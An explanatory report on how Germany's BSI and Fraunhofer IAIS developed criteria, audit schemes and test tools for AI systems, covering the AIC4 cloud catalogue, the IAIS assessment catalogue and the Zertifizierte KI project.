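# The BSI's role in Zertifizierte KI: Germany's federal IT security agency and AI testing criteria

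## How the BSI joined the plan for an AI certificate, 2019 to 2020

Zertifizierte KI (German for "Certified AI") is a research project that develops criteria, methods and tools for testing AI systems. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia funds it, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute near Bonn, leads it. The project grew out of a plan, public since 2019, for a certificate that would show buyers and users which AI applications they can trust. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, its German initials) has been involved in that plan almost from the beginning.

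### The institutions

The BSI, Germany's federal cyber security agency, dates from 1991 and is based in Bonn. It works to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the IT of the state, businesses and citizens, and it also certifies IT products. In 2019 it set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence. On its overview page *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency argues that standards for conventional IT do not carry over directly to modern AI systems, so auditors need suitable criteria, methods and tools before anyone can issue security certificates. The centre coordinates the development of these. Besides security in the narrow sense, its remit covers explainability, fairness and the quality of training data. Its first result was AIC4, a 2021 catalogue of criteria for AI services in the cloud.

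The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) is in Sankt Augustin, just outside Bonn. It belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German organisation for applied research, and had about 300 staff in 2020. The computer scientist Stefan Wrobel heads the institute.

The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia launched KI.NRW, its AI competence platform, at the end of 2018 to strengthen AI research, bring results into companies and support vocational training. Certification of AI systems, with a seal of quality for trustworthy AI, was a central part of the platform's programme. IAIS, which runs the platform's office, was also to develop the certificate under KI.NRW.

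### Criterion, test method, audit report, certificate

A bicycle helmet shows what these four terms mean. A criterion is a requirement, for example that the helmet must keep the shock to the head below a stated limit in a fall. A test method is a way to check whether the helmet meets that requirement. An examiner straps the helmet onto a metal head with a sensor inside, drops it from a set height onto an anvil and reads off the value. An audit report is an independent auditor's written account of what the auditor examined and whether the maker met the criteria. Readers still have to decide whether that is good enough. With a certificate, an authorised body working under a published scheme formally confirms that the helmet meets the requirements, so buyers only need to look for the mark.

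The BSI's own procedure for IT products separates the evaluation report from the certificate. It follows the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of software and hardware. *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, a November 2020 white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, describes the steps. The applicant applies to the BSI and hires a testing laboratory that the BSI has recognised. The laboratory evaluates the product and sends its report to the applicant and the BSI. If the product has passed, the BSI issues the certificate.

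In November 2020, Heesen and colleagues still found hardly any recognised AI standards concrete enough to certify against. *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2019), the certification plan's first white paper, by Cremers, Englander and colleagues, explains why AI was also hard to test. Testers of ordinary software break a program into small units and check each one, but nobody can take a trained model apart in this way. In general, nobody can write down a formula for which inputs are admissible either. In the paper's example, inconspicuous stickers on traffic signs completely threw off a system for recognising them. Examiners therefore have to test statistically, measuring how the model performs on separate test data, which should resemble the data it will meet in use.

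### The announcement of May 2019

On 22 May 2019, at the 16th German IT Security Congress in Bonn-Bad Godesberg, Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI announced that they would develop a test catalogue for the responsible use of AI applications. According to the IAIS press release, *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019), the aim was to set concrete quality and security standards that technical testing organisations could later use to judge AI applications. The partners promised the catalogue for early 2020.

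IAIS brought its knowledge of machine learning and a consortium it was already leading. The law professor Frauke Rostalski of the University of Cologne led the group on legal questions, and the philosopher Markus Gabriel's team at the University of Bonn also had a central part. The BSI was to bring its long experience in IT security and in shaping and recognising IT test standards. Dirk Hecker, the deputy head of IAIS, stressed that organisations throughout Germany recognise and apply the BSI's standards. This recognition mattered a good deal for a certificate because, as Heesen and colleagues note, anyone can in principle devise and award a quality seal. A seal from a research institute alone would have had little official weight.

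Andreas Pinkwart, then the state's minister for economic affairs, said certification would secure the quality mark "AI Made in Germany". The BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, was more reserved. He spoke of the agency's years of work on AI and of "requirements and standards" that would improve information security and strengthen people's trust in new technology. He did not mention a certificate in the statement that Fraunhofer IAIS printed.

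Later that year, Cremers and 12 colleagues, all from IAIS and the universities of Bonn and Cologne, filled in the plan. They named six fields for an examiner to cover: fairness, transparency, autonomy and control, data protection, security and reliability. They also gave the BSI a more definite job. Its experience was to help reconcile the catalogue's aims with existing standards and mark the catalogue off from existing catalogues and laws, for instance on IT security and data protection. On an ambitious schedule, the partners meant to publish the first version and certify the first applications in early 2020. That version would have limits, for example for systems that keep learning in operation and for the control of safety-critical applications.

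The partners missed the date. At the end of 2020, Wrobel was still promising the first tests with companies for the following year, and IAIS did not publish its AI assessment catalogue until 2021.

### The agreement of November 2020

Schönbohm and Wrobel signed a cooperation agreement on 24 November 2020, with Pinkwart present. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020) calls it the next big step towards AI certification "made in Germany". The partners' stated aim, more modest than that of 2019, was to develop test procedures that could serve as a basis for technical standards. In 2019 the catalogue and the first certificates were due to arrive almost together. Under the new plan, test procedures would come first, followed by standards and then certification, and the press release gives no date for a first certificate.

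The agreement covered tests of both products and processes. A product test examines what the system does and how it works, while a process test examines how a company develops, introduces and maintains it. Heesen and colleagues give questions for each. For fairness, a product examiner asks whether the input data contain features that count as discriminatory, and a process examiner asks whether the company has internal controls for avoiding discrimination. A process certificate has the practical advantage of staying valid when the system changes. This is because the certification does not examine the finished system, so a company with good controls can still ship a biased model. The white paper recommends a product certificate or a mixture of the two, rather than a process certificate alone.

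Zertifizierte KI was to be the first large project under the agreement, starting in early 2021. Fraunhofer IAIS announced "user circles", working groups for particular industries or technologies, in which companies would say what tests they needed, help set criteria and carry out pilot tests. The companies were to come from telecommunications, banking, insurance, chemicals and retail, and many were to be members of the DAX 30, then Germany's main share index.

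### Who would test, and who would have to be tested

Neither press release describes a certification scheme in any detail. The fullest account comes from the Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that the federal research ministry started in 2017. It published two papers in 2020, both titled *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, and Wrobel contributed to both.

The earlier paper mostly collects open questions. In April 2020, *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, by Heesen, Wrobel and others, still listed "who should carry out the certification?" among them. Cremers and colleagues had said only in general terms that accredited, neutral testers should do it.

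By November, Heesen and colleagues had a proposal based on what they call criticality, which depends more on how a system is used than on its technology. Criticality rises with the harm the system could do to life, health, the environment or personal rights. It also rises as the people affected have fewer options, for instance because they cannot switch the system off, change its settings or choose another product. They warn against adding these factors up mechanically. A robot vacuum cleaner is highly autonomous but mostly harmless. It is a more serious concern if it sends data about the household to its manufacturer.

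The state's involvement grows with criticality, and the paper illustrates the steps with examples:

| Example | What the state would require | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Nothing; the provider may volunteer | Nobody, the manufacturer or a third party |
| Algorithm that allocates university places | Certification | Accredited third parties |
| Credit scoring by a firm with great market power | Certification | A public authority |
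| Self-driving cars on public roads | Official approval before use | Bodies that the state appoints |
| Remote biometric identification | Possibly a restriction or ban | The state |

Certification would therefore be voluntary for most systems and compulsory for some. The state would judge how critical an application is, or choose who does, when it makes certification compulsory; otherwise the company or the developer would judge. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny would then have a reason to rate its own product as harmless. To address this, the paper recommends that regulators set the thresholds between the levels after further research and a public debate. It does not propose any thresholds.

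Heesen and colleagues wanted existing bodies to do the testing. The TÜV organisations, which inspect cars and industrial plant in Germany, could test functional safety, while the BSI and the laboratories it recognises could test IT security. All of them would have to expand first, because they lacked standards, tools and often expertise in AI. Heesen and colleagues also suggested involving research institutes in technically demanding cases, which was sensible, though an institute such as IAIS stood to gain from it. Providers would obtain a certificate before putting a system on the market. Systems that keep learning would be retested at regular intervals, much as cars are, and testers might compare the current version with a "frozen" older one to see what had changed.

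### What the BSI itself said

The white paper proposes an IT security role for the BSI, but neither Plattform paper has an author from the agency, and no part of the scheme is BSI policy.

Schönbohm's position was clearer in 2020 than in 2019. At the signing he said that trust in new technology arises partly through "transparent testing, evaluation and certification" of AI systems, and that test procedures are the foundation for uniform standards. Schönbohm (2021) gave the same order on a slide at an AI symposium in June 2021: technical guidelines, then standards, then certification schemes. The BSI adds on its overview page that qualified auditors should do the auditing. In these statements, neither Schönbohm nor the BSI took a position on the more contentious questions of who judges criticality and whether certification should be compulsory. The agency had endorsed certification as a goal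 and committed to work on test procedures, but it had not promised to issue an AI certificate.

### The project's formal shape

Zertifizierte KI began in March 2021. According to *Certified AI*, the project page of the German Institute for Standardization (DIN), it was originally planned to run for five years and has since been extended to December 2026. The economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia funds the project. IAIS coordinates it, and the other main partners are DIN, the University of Cologne (criminal law and legal philosophy), the University of Bonn (computer science and philosophy) and RWTH Aachen (innovation and strategy). DIN helps organise the user circles and brings the project's results into European and international standardisation.

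The page lists the BSI as an associated partner, which means it takes part alongside the main partners. About 25 other organisations, from fields such as finance, telecommunications and chemicals, have the same status.

In April 2020 Heesen presented "Certified AI" as a five-year programme led jointly by the BSI and IAIS, with a test approach modelled on the Common Criteria as a basis for discussion. By November the white paper gave the BSI a smaller role, listing it simply as one of the participating institutions. The April description may have referred to the wider cooperation between the BSI and IAIS, with the funded project as only one part of it. The BSI's overview page does not settle the matter. It names the TÜV association and a different Fraunhofer institute, the Heinrich Hertz Institute, as partners in its work on auditing AI, and mentions neither IAIS nor Zertifizierte KI. DIN's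 page lists the BSI's status but does not assign it a task.

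## The AIC4 catalogue of 2021: what it requires and how it is audited

The BSI published its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* on 2 February 2021, ten weeks after signing its cooperation agreement with Fraunhofer IAIS and a month before Zertifizierte KI began. The catalogue was apparently the BSI's own work rather than a product of that partnership. The agency presents it as an initial result of its AI centre, and its web page on the catalogue, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, mentions neither the institute nor the project.

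*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the English edition of IAIS's AI assessment catalogue, lists AIC4 among the existing approaches that it complements. *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung* (Meyer-Vitali, 2025), an overview of AI standards, also lists AIC4 and the IAIS catalogue as separate sources. The IAIS researchers knew AIC4 well enough to criticise it, but none of these publications shows that the project used it or contributed to it.

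AIC4 still matters for the planned certificate because it put AI criteria from the BSI into practical use within months. Companies could have their services audited against it in 2021, when neither a certificate nor an agreed set of test methods existed.

### An extension of C5

AIC4 builds on C5, the BSI's catalogue of minimum security requirements for cloud services (computing power, storage or software rented over the internet). The agency first published C5 in 2016. According to the BSI's *Criteria catalogue C5*, auditors have issued over a dozen attestations (formal audit reports) under it to German, European and global providers, and smaller firms now use it too. In the foreword to the second edition, *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020), the agency's president argued that digitalisation can succeed only if cloud services demonstrably reach a generally accepted level of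 security.

By early 2021 the BSI thought C5 was no longer enough for services that use AI, because these services face new security threats (reported by the news site datensicherheit.de in *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘AIC4’*, 2021). AIC4 adds criteria for these threats without repeating those in C5. A customer therefore usually needs both a C5 audit report on conventional IT security and an AIC4 audit report on AI-specific risks.

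The auditing firm KPMG says providers can have an AIC4 audit only if they already hold a valid C5 attestation. The BSI also calls C5 a prerequisite, but adds that providers could in principle combine AIC4 with another comparable cloud catalogue. Using C5 saves work. Hendrik Reese of the auditing firm PwC, quoted in Cognigy's *Explainable AI*, points out that auditors can refer to controls from the C5 audit, for example for the operation of the service, and concentrate on the AI.

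### The seven areas

The AIC4 criteria fall into seven areas and cover a service from development through testing and validation to operation. The table draws on descriptions by the BSI and by Cognigy, which makes phone bots and chatbots for customer service and went through an AIC4 audit in 2021.

| Area | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Security and robustness | Analyse attacks specific to AI, test for them regularly and take measures against them |
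| Performance and functionality | Define how well the service should work, then train, validate and test it accordingly |
| Reliability | Provide enough resources for operation, keep logs and backups, and investigate errors and failures |
| Data quality | Make sure that the data are good enough, and plentiful enough, for the intended use |
| Data management | Take data from trusted sources, document them, and control who has access |
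| Explainability | Work out where users need explanations, provide them where possible and state their limits |
| Bias | Look for bias with mathematical methods, disclose it and reduce it |

Security and robustness is the area closest to the BSI's usual work. SR-02, the criterion the agency explains most fully, requires a provider to include AI-specific attacks in its risk management. Some of these attacks can extract confidential training data from a trained model even if nobody breaks into the database. The provider must also analyse what could happen if the system is not robust, put safeguards in place and tell customers the type, extent and limits of the service's robustness.

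Some criteria in other areas also serve security. DM-02, under data management, requires the provider to control access to training and input data. This protects confidentiality and helps keep unauthorised people from changing what the model learns by altering its training data.

According to Cognigy, the catalogue proposes measuring performance with metrics such as accuracy, error rate and sensitivity (the share of real cases that a system catches). A provider can use them to check whether the service performs as promised in the contract and to provide a baseline for later versions.

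Under the explainability criteria, EX-01 and EX-02, the provider analyses whether its service needs to be explainable and only has to take measures if it finds that it does. A provider could find that very little needs explaining. The BSI acknowledges that the provider's own decisions largely shape these criteria, so it wants the analysis, the measures and their limitations set out in the audit report, where customers can see the provider's reasoning.

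Bias has a narrower meaning in AIC4 than in most discussions of AI. The BSI states that it has no mandate to judge ethical or moral questions, so the catalogue covers bias only where it affects information security. It does not cover whether a system treats groups of people fairly, although fairness was one of the six fields in the 2019 plan for the certificate.

### One criterion at work

Suppose a company offers a cloud service that recognises objects in photographs. A road maintenance firm wants to use it to keep an inventory of traffic signs from pictures its vans take.

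The provider starts from C5, where criterion OIS-06 requires a systematic process for identifying and managing risks such as stolen passwords or a failed data centre. SR-02 extends this process to attacks on the AI. An attacker could put stickers on a sign so that the model misreads it, slip wrongly labelled pictures into the training data, or send the service thousands of queries to reconstruct pictures it was trained on.

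In the sticker example, the provider tests the model on photographs of altered signs and finds that it recognises only 80% of them, compared with 97% of clean signs (the figures are invented). The provider adds altered signs to the training data, which raises recognition of altered signs to 90%, and documents the tests, the countermeasure and the remaining weakness. An independent auditor examines the provider's processes and controls and describes the results in a report.

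The road maintenance firm has to decide whether 90% is enough. It may well be if staff check the inventory anyway, but a carmaker that wanted to use the same service in a self-driving car would have to reach a different conclusion from the same report. The BSI leaves this decision to customers, who are also responsible for any remaining risk.

Poretschkin and colleagues object that AIC4 neither specifies the requirements for AI-specific risks nor offers guidance on assessing whether a particular system meets them. In the bicycle helmet example, this would be like requiring the maker to protect the head from shocks without specifying the height of the drop or the highest permissible reading.

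The missing limits are easier to defend than the missing methods. A single pass mark would make little sense for services with such different uses, and Poretschkin and colleagues themselves want thresholds to vary with the application. They cite the BLEU score, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a human one. Germany's AI standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. But a shared test method would have been useful whatever the threshold, because a customer cannot compare two providers' reports if one tests its model with stickers and the other with fog.

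The BSI could hardly have supplied reliable methods for everything in 2021. The agency calls it an open question how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability, especially in neural networks, because researchers have yet to settle many of the fundamentals. AIC4 therefore requires providers to disclose what they did, so an AIC4 audit leans towards a process test, with the weakness that Heesen and colleagues described.

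### The audit report

AIC4 audits can follow the same accountancy model as C5 audits. The BSI's *Anforderungskatalog Cloud Computing (C5)*, the first edition of C5, names ISAE 3000 (Revised) as the auditing standard. Accountants use this international standard to examine something other than past financial statements. The provider describes its system, and the auditor checks it against the criteria and reports any deviations. This is why firms such as PwC and KPMG, best known for auditing company accounts, also audit AI services.

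The auditing firm BDO's *BSI C5* describes two types of C5 report. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the provider's controls, and a Type 2 report assesses whether they were effective over a period of time. For the sign-recognition service, a Type 1 auditor would ask whether the rules on access to the training data are suitable. A Type 2 auditor would also look for evidence that staff followed them, which makes the Type 2 report more informative. According to Rödl & Partner (2025), a German advisory firm, a C5 Type 2 report has been mandatory for cloud services in healthcare since July 2025. AIC4, by contrast, is voluntary, and the BSI stresses that its criteria are not regulation.

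The BSI wrote the criteria and, in the catalogue's fourth chapter, outlined how an audit could apply them and what qualifications auditors should have. It takes no part in the audits themselves and does not choose or recommend auditors. Nobody has to tell the agency about an audit, and it neither receives nor reviews the reports.

The BSI issues certificates itself under the Common Criteria, but it says no certification procedure exists for AIC4. The BSI's name on an AIC4 report therefore shows only that it wrote the criteria, and customers have to judge the auditor's competence and independence without its help. The BSI advises customers to request both the C5 and the AIC4 report before using a service and regularly afterwards, for example every year, and to study the reports closely.

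### The case for transparency

The BSI bases its case for AIC4 on a problem particular to the cloud. Provider and customer must each analyse their own risks, but the customer usually cannot see how the provider has protected the service. A road maintenance firm that trained its own model could inspect the training data and test the model with its own attacks. If it rents the model, it depends on what the provider chooses to reveal, and an independent audit gives it more reliable information than the provider's advertising.

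The BSI makes the same argument when it compares AIC4 with ALTAI, a list of questions from the European Commission's expert group on AI. Companies use ALTAI to assess their own systems, and it covers environmental, ethical and legal matters as well as technical ones. AIC4 is much narrower, but an auditor can formally check a provider against it, which is not possible with ALTAI. The agency considers them complementary, since a company that builds a rented AI service into its own product would struggle to answer ALTAI's security questions without an audit report from the provider.

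This is a good argument for customers with a security department, but a weaker one for a small business, which may have no one who can read a long technical report and judge whether the remaining risks matter. Such buyers would benefit most from a certificate, which AIC4 does not provide.

The catalogue also has technical gaps. The BSI wrote it for common machine learning methods such as deep neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), typically applied to images, text and speech. It did not focus on federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a model together without pooling their data, or on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The BSI says parts of the criteria still apply to these methods but need adapting. In federated learning, for instance, the provider may never see the training data whose quality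 it is supposed to check. The gap for reinforcement learning has become more serious since 2021 because developers now routinely use this method to train large language models.

### What the first audited providers claimed

On 15 June 2021, four months after the BSI published the catalogue, Cognigy announced that PwC had tested its chatbot platform under AIC4. Cognigy's *AIC4 Tested* (2021) adds that a suite of Deutsche Telekom products containing the platform had also passed. It is hard to say how many providers have followed, since they do not have to report audits to the BSI.

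The announcement claims more than an AIC4 audit can establish. Its headline calls the platform "Officially Certified", although no certification procedure existed. It also advertises bots that are "unprejudiced, and GDPR-compliant", meaning that they comply with the EU's data protection law. But according to the BSI, an AIC4 audit does not determine whether a service handles personal data lawfully, and the catalogue covers bias only as a security matter. Cognigy's own overview acknowledges that AIC4 is not designed to assess bias from an ethical perspective.

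KPMG also advertises "AIC4 certification". It recommends an AIC4 audit as security evidence for providers preparing for the AI Act, the EU's AI regulation, on the grounds that the catalogue turns many of the Act's security aspects into verifiable criteria. An audit may well help a provider get its documents in order, though KPMG has an obvious interest in selling audits. Both companies' wording suggests that there was demand for an official mark and that buyers could easily mistake an audit report for one.

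### A catalogue left as it was

The BSI originally meant to keep AIC4 up to date, and parts of its website still reflect that plan. On its overview page on AI, the agency states that it revises the criteria regularly. On its AIC4 page, it promises a revision that will cover federated and reinforcement learning. Further down the same page, however, the BSI says it has decided not to update the current version, because international work on test criteria and methods is still under way and changing fast. It wants AIC4 to contribute to that work and to future European certification schemes.

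The reason is understandable, since a German catalogue revised on its own might soon have clashed with international standards. But providers and auditors still have only the February 2021 text, with the gaps the BSI had planned to close.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026), the BSI published a new edition of C5 on 7 April 2026. It has 168 criteria in 17 domains and applies from 1 June 2027. The new edition replaces that of 2020 and, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, contains a German interpretation of the planned EU certification scheme for cloud services.

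The new edition may do little to update AIC4. Rödl & Partner wrote in December 2025 that the draft gave more weight to requirements for using AI, but Digital Policy Alert does not list AI among the new topics in the final version. AIC4 was written as an extension of the 2020 edition, so auditors will probably have to work out how its criteria fit the new one.

The BSI has since published a German draft of a broader framework for auditing AI, called A5, and invited comments until 31 August 2026. The IT security firm usd describes A5 as a standardised framework for assessing trustworthy AI systems, intended for everyone from developers to operators. A5 is meant to supply an audit methodology as well as criteria, which could fill part of the gap that Poretschkin and colleagues found in AIC4.

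## Security testing in the project's own catalogue and tools, from 2021

Fraunhofer IAIS published its AI assessment catalogue in German in July 2021, five months after the BSI's AIC4. Work on the catalogue had begun before Zertifizierte KI, and in the foreword the state's economics minister, Andreas Pinkwart, presented the new project as the way to continue that work. The catalogue has more than 160 pages, and *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains over 200 criteria. The catalogue guides developers in building trustworthy AI and gives assessors a structure for examining it.

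### How an assessment works

The developer and the assessor first decide what to examine. The catalogue covers the trained model and the ordinary software and equipment around it, which it calls the embedding. In a self-driving car, for instance, a pedestrian detector includes the software that checks its outputs for consistency, but the route planner is a separate system.

The developer next rates how much protection the application needs in each of the six fields from the 2019 plan, which the catalogue calls dimensions. They include fairness, reliability, and safety and security. The rating is low, medium or high, depending on the damage a malfunction could do. A low rating ends the examination of that dimension, so an industrial application that processes no personal data and hardly affects people can skip fairness, for example. Reliability always rates at least medium. Poretschkin and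 colleagues reason that if an application's errors did no harm, a random generator could replace it.

In each remaining dimension, the developer analyses the risks, sets objectives and turns the objectives into criteria, expressed where possible as metrics with target ranges. The catalogue lists established metrics but leaves the targets to the developer, who has to justify each choice.

The developer then takes measures concerning the data, the model, the embedding or later operation to meet the criteria. The catalogue states whether each measure requires documentation, a test report or a process description. The developer does not have to take every measure, as long as the chosen ones together reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

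Finally, the developer argues that this has worked. For each risk area, the developer compares the results with the criteria and records any shortfall. The developer then rates the remaining risks in each dimension as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. The last step is to weigh the dimensions against each other, since publishing more about a model makes it more transparent but can also help attackers. Assessors may accept a limited shortfall if the developer can show that such a conflict makes it unavoidable.

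### A pedestrian detector as an example

Pedestrian detection in a self-driving car needs a high level of protection for reliability and for safety and security, because an error can injure someone. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow the catalogue.

Under reliability, the developer describes the conditions in which the detector has to work, such as city streets by day and night, and sets a boundary for the disturbed inputs it must handle. For instance, it must still find people who are up to half hidden. Beyond that boundary, the system should detect that it cannot process the input reliably instead of producing a guess. Disturbances include camera noise, bad weather and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause large errors. Attackers can create adversarial examples deliberately.

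Suppose the developer sets a detection target of 99% for fully visible pedestrians and 95% for half-hidden ones. On images not used in training, the model detects 99.4% of the fully visible pedestrians and 93% of the half-hidden ones. The developer adds more pictures of half-hidden people to the training data and looks for rare, difficult cases, such as a ball rolling onto the road from behind a parked car. The test images must differ enough from the new training images to show whether the model has only learned particular disturbances. For example, a model trained on pictures rotated by 90 degrees may still fail on pictures rotated by 45. After retraining, the model detects 94.5% of half-hidden pedestrians. The developer records the shortfall and repeats the tests in the car, where the camera and other software may change the inputs.

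The safety and security dimension mainly concerns the safeguards around the model. If the detector reports a pedestrian moving at 35 km/h, a second unit should check the result. If the detector fails completely, the car might slow down gradually and send warning signals. A second sensor could also make up for the missing half a percentage point. If it catches nine out of ten half-hidden pedestrians that the camera misses, the share missed falls from 5.5% to 0.55%. This calculation fails if both sensors perform poorly in the same situations, so the catalogue requires evidence that the safeguards are unlikely to fail together.

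The same dimension covers IT security, in particular integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) and availability (it works when needed). An attacker could alter the training data or the trained model, so the developer has to specify who may see or change which data. The developer can also use checksums to detect tampering, encryption to keep the model secret, logs to trace incidents and backups to restore an earlier version.

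The catalogue gives availability an unusual meaning for AI, treating a chatbot that has picked up bad language from its users as partly unavailable even if it still answers on time.

The catalogue therefore covers deliberate manipulation under both reliability, where the developer makes the model harder to fool, and security, where the developer makes it harder for an attacker to access the model or learn how it works. Using both defences is sensible because neither is complete.

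### What the catalogue takes from the BSI

The protection analysis follows IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's method for basic IT security. Both IT-Grundschutz and the Common Criteria serve as models for analysing a particular system's risks before setting requirements for it.

At least seven security measures are marked as drawing on C5, the BSI's cloud catalogue. They cover security guidelines, physical protection, secure communication, access rights, logging, staff training and emergency management. *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz*, the German original by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, also quotes the BSI in its introduction on the need for standards, technical guidelines, test criteria and test methods.

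The IAIS catalogue leaves out code quality, hardware security and the general security of the surrounding software, and IAIS did not try to replace conventional IT security standards with it. A developer who followed only this catalogue could protect a model well against manipulated pictures and still run it on an insecure server.

### Comparison with AIC4

| | AIC4 | AI assessment catalogue |
|---|---|---|
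| What is examined | A cloud service and the provider's controls | One AI application in its intended use, in the cloud or elsewhere |
| Who examines it | An independent auditor | The developer, an outside assessor or both |
| Which properties count | Mainly security and technical quality; bias only as a security matter | Security and technical quality, but also fairness, data protection and human control |

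Unlike AIC4, the IAIS catalogue leans towards a product test. It also covers some processes, because an application can change after the assessment. Before launch, an assessor mainly judges whether the planned processes would be sufficient. Once the application is running, the assessor should also check that staff follow them.

An assessor can work from the developer's documentation or carry out independent tests, which give more assurance. The catalogue is less strict than AIC4 about independence, since developers can also use it on their own.

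IAIS had criticised AIC4 for its lack of guidance, and its own catalogue goes much further, with metrics, types of test and a structure for the final argument. But the developer still chooses the metrics and the targets. One pedestrian detector could pass with a target of 95% and another with a target of 90%, and a buyer would have to read the justifications to notice the difference.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) describes the catalogue as the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI, but cumbersome for practitioners. A developer who wants to check every measure for the training data, for example, has to look through all six dimensions.

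### From criteria to tests

In 2023 the project turned to the tools that examiners would need. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, a white paper from May of that year, proposes three levels of assurance. At the first level, an examiner checks documentation, for instance using the catalogue. The second adds technical tests by qualified examiners. The third adds a formal argument that the developer has dealt with all the AI risks. Researchers cannot yet provide such an argument for every kind of model.

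The white paper describes a shared software platform and six tools or methods for the second level. The platform stores the versions of the model, the data and the test procedure, so another examiner can repeat a test under the same conditions. One tool compares models over several runs and tests statistically whether a difference could be due to chance. Another helps people explore a model's errors visually.

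Semantic testing looks for weaknesses that an average score can hide. Testers describe the possible inputs in terms that people understand, such as the colour of a car, and measure performance separately for each value. Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 9,800 of 10,000 people in a test, or 98%, but only 210 of the 300 who wear dark clothes at night, or 70%. Real pictures often lack the necessary labels, so testers frequently use artificial ones, for which they know every detail. The method can only find weaknesses linked to characteristics that testers have thought to describe, and good results on artificial pictures may not carry over to real streets.

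Fuzzing, a technique borrowed from software testing, searches more widely. The tool takes a test input, changes it at random and gives it to the model. It keeps the new input if the model makes a mistake, or if the input triggers behaviour that earlier tests did not reach. It repeats this until the test budget runs out or a critical error appears.

For a neural network, the tool can measure this coverage by counting the neurons that the tests have strongly activated. Fraunhofer IAIS suggests that such a measure could indicate when a test is sufficiently complete. That seems optimistic, since tests might activate every neuron and still leave out an important situation on the road.

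Two further tools help examiners deal with errors. One estimates the uncertainty of each model output. In the white paper's example, a driving system reports four objects, two of which do not exist, and a filter can remove these two because their uncertainty is high. The other tool, RuleCreator, looks for simple rules that describe when a model fails. It might find that a speech system often fails for men with a Frisian accent.

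None of the tools in the set is specifically for simulating an attacker, which is an obvious gap for security testing. Fuzzing and semantic testing can reveal weaknesses that an attacker might use, but random changes mostly show how a model handles ordinary disturbances. An attacker looks for the worst case and may need only one, so a detector that withstands 10,000 random changes could still fail against one designed to fool it. The catalogue provides for tests with deliberately manipulated inputs, so the tools of 2023 covered only part of what its criteria require.

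The white paper also called for standards that let test tools work together and criteria for approving the tools. The project took up the subject in DIN SPEC 92006, a specification for AI test tools. A DIN SPEC is quicker to produce than a full German standard because it does not need the same broad consensus. Rules for tools matter because a faulty tool could give an unsafe model a good result, and examiners who use different tools may get results they cannot compare.

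### Pilot tests and AI in operation

Pinkwart writes in his foreword that IAIS had successfully tried out the catalogue in pilot assessments with companies, but he does not name the companies or the applications, or explain what counted as success. The 2023 white paper recommends pilot tests to companies but reports no results. Neither publication therefore offers much evidence on how long an assessment takes, what it costs or whether two assessors would reach the same conclusion.

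Fraunhofer IAIS also has an interest in the catalogue's success. According to its *AI Assessment Catalog*, the institute provides the document free of charge and offers to help companies with assessments.

The 2026 white paper gives a more concrete case, although it concerns development rather than an independent test. Fink and colleagues start from MLOps, a common way of organising the development, release and monitoring of machine learning systems. They argue that MLOps does not sufficiently address trustworthiness and legal compliance, and call their extended version "Trustworthy AI Operations".

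Under this approach, developers build up the evidence as they work by keeping a short profile of the system, a description of its architecture, data sheets, a catalogue of metrics and records of important decisions. If the team behind the pedestrian detector chose a target of 95%, an assessor could later look up the reasons in a decision record instead of relying on the developers' memories. The EU's AI Act gives companies a further reason to do this, since it requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

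The white paper uses the company BITMARCK to show how these methods can fit into existing development processes. One author works there, so the case draws on inside knowledge but is not an outside evaluation. Good records also make an assessment easier, but they do not show that the model withstands an attack.

### The BSI's part in this work

The catalogue's English edition has ten authors and the 2023 white paper has four, all from IAIS or the University of Bonn. The 2026 paper has authors from IAIS and BITMARCK. The BSI was an associated partner throughout but supplied no author for any of the three publications, and the white paper does not mention it.

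It is unclear from the author lists whether BSI staff commented on drafts, joined the user circles or took part in pilot tests. The clearest trace of the agency is the use of IT-Grundschutz and C5, but both are public, and IAIS could have used them without a cooperation agreement.

### The BSI's own research on auditing AI

The BSI meanwhile worked with other partners, the TÜV association and Fraunhofer's Heinrich Hertz Institute, to study how far AI can be audited. They published two papers under the title *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, in 2021 and 2022.

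The first found that there was still no generally accepted framework for auditing AI and that desirable properties, such as robustness and performance, often conflict. It recommended starting with selected security-critical applications, using the experience to build a general set of tools, and then developing technical guidelines and standards. The second proposed a "Certification Readiness Matrix" to track how far auditors can examine each aspect of an AI system over its life cycle.

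Unlike the BSI, IAIS started with a general catalogue for almost any machine learning application, which users then adapt to their own case. Developers can use a general catalogue immediately, but a narrower start makes it easier to find out which tests work. The project later moved closer to the BSI's approach with catalogues for particular sectors.

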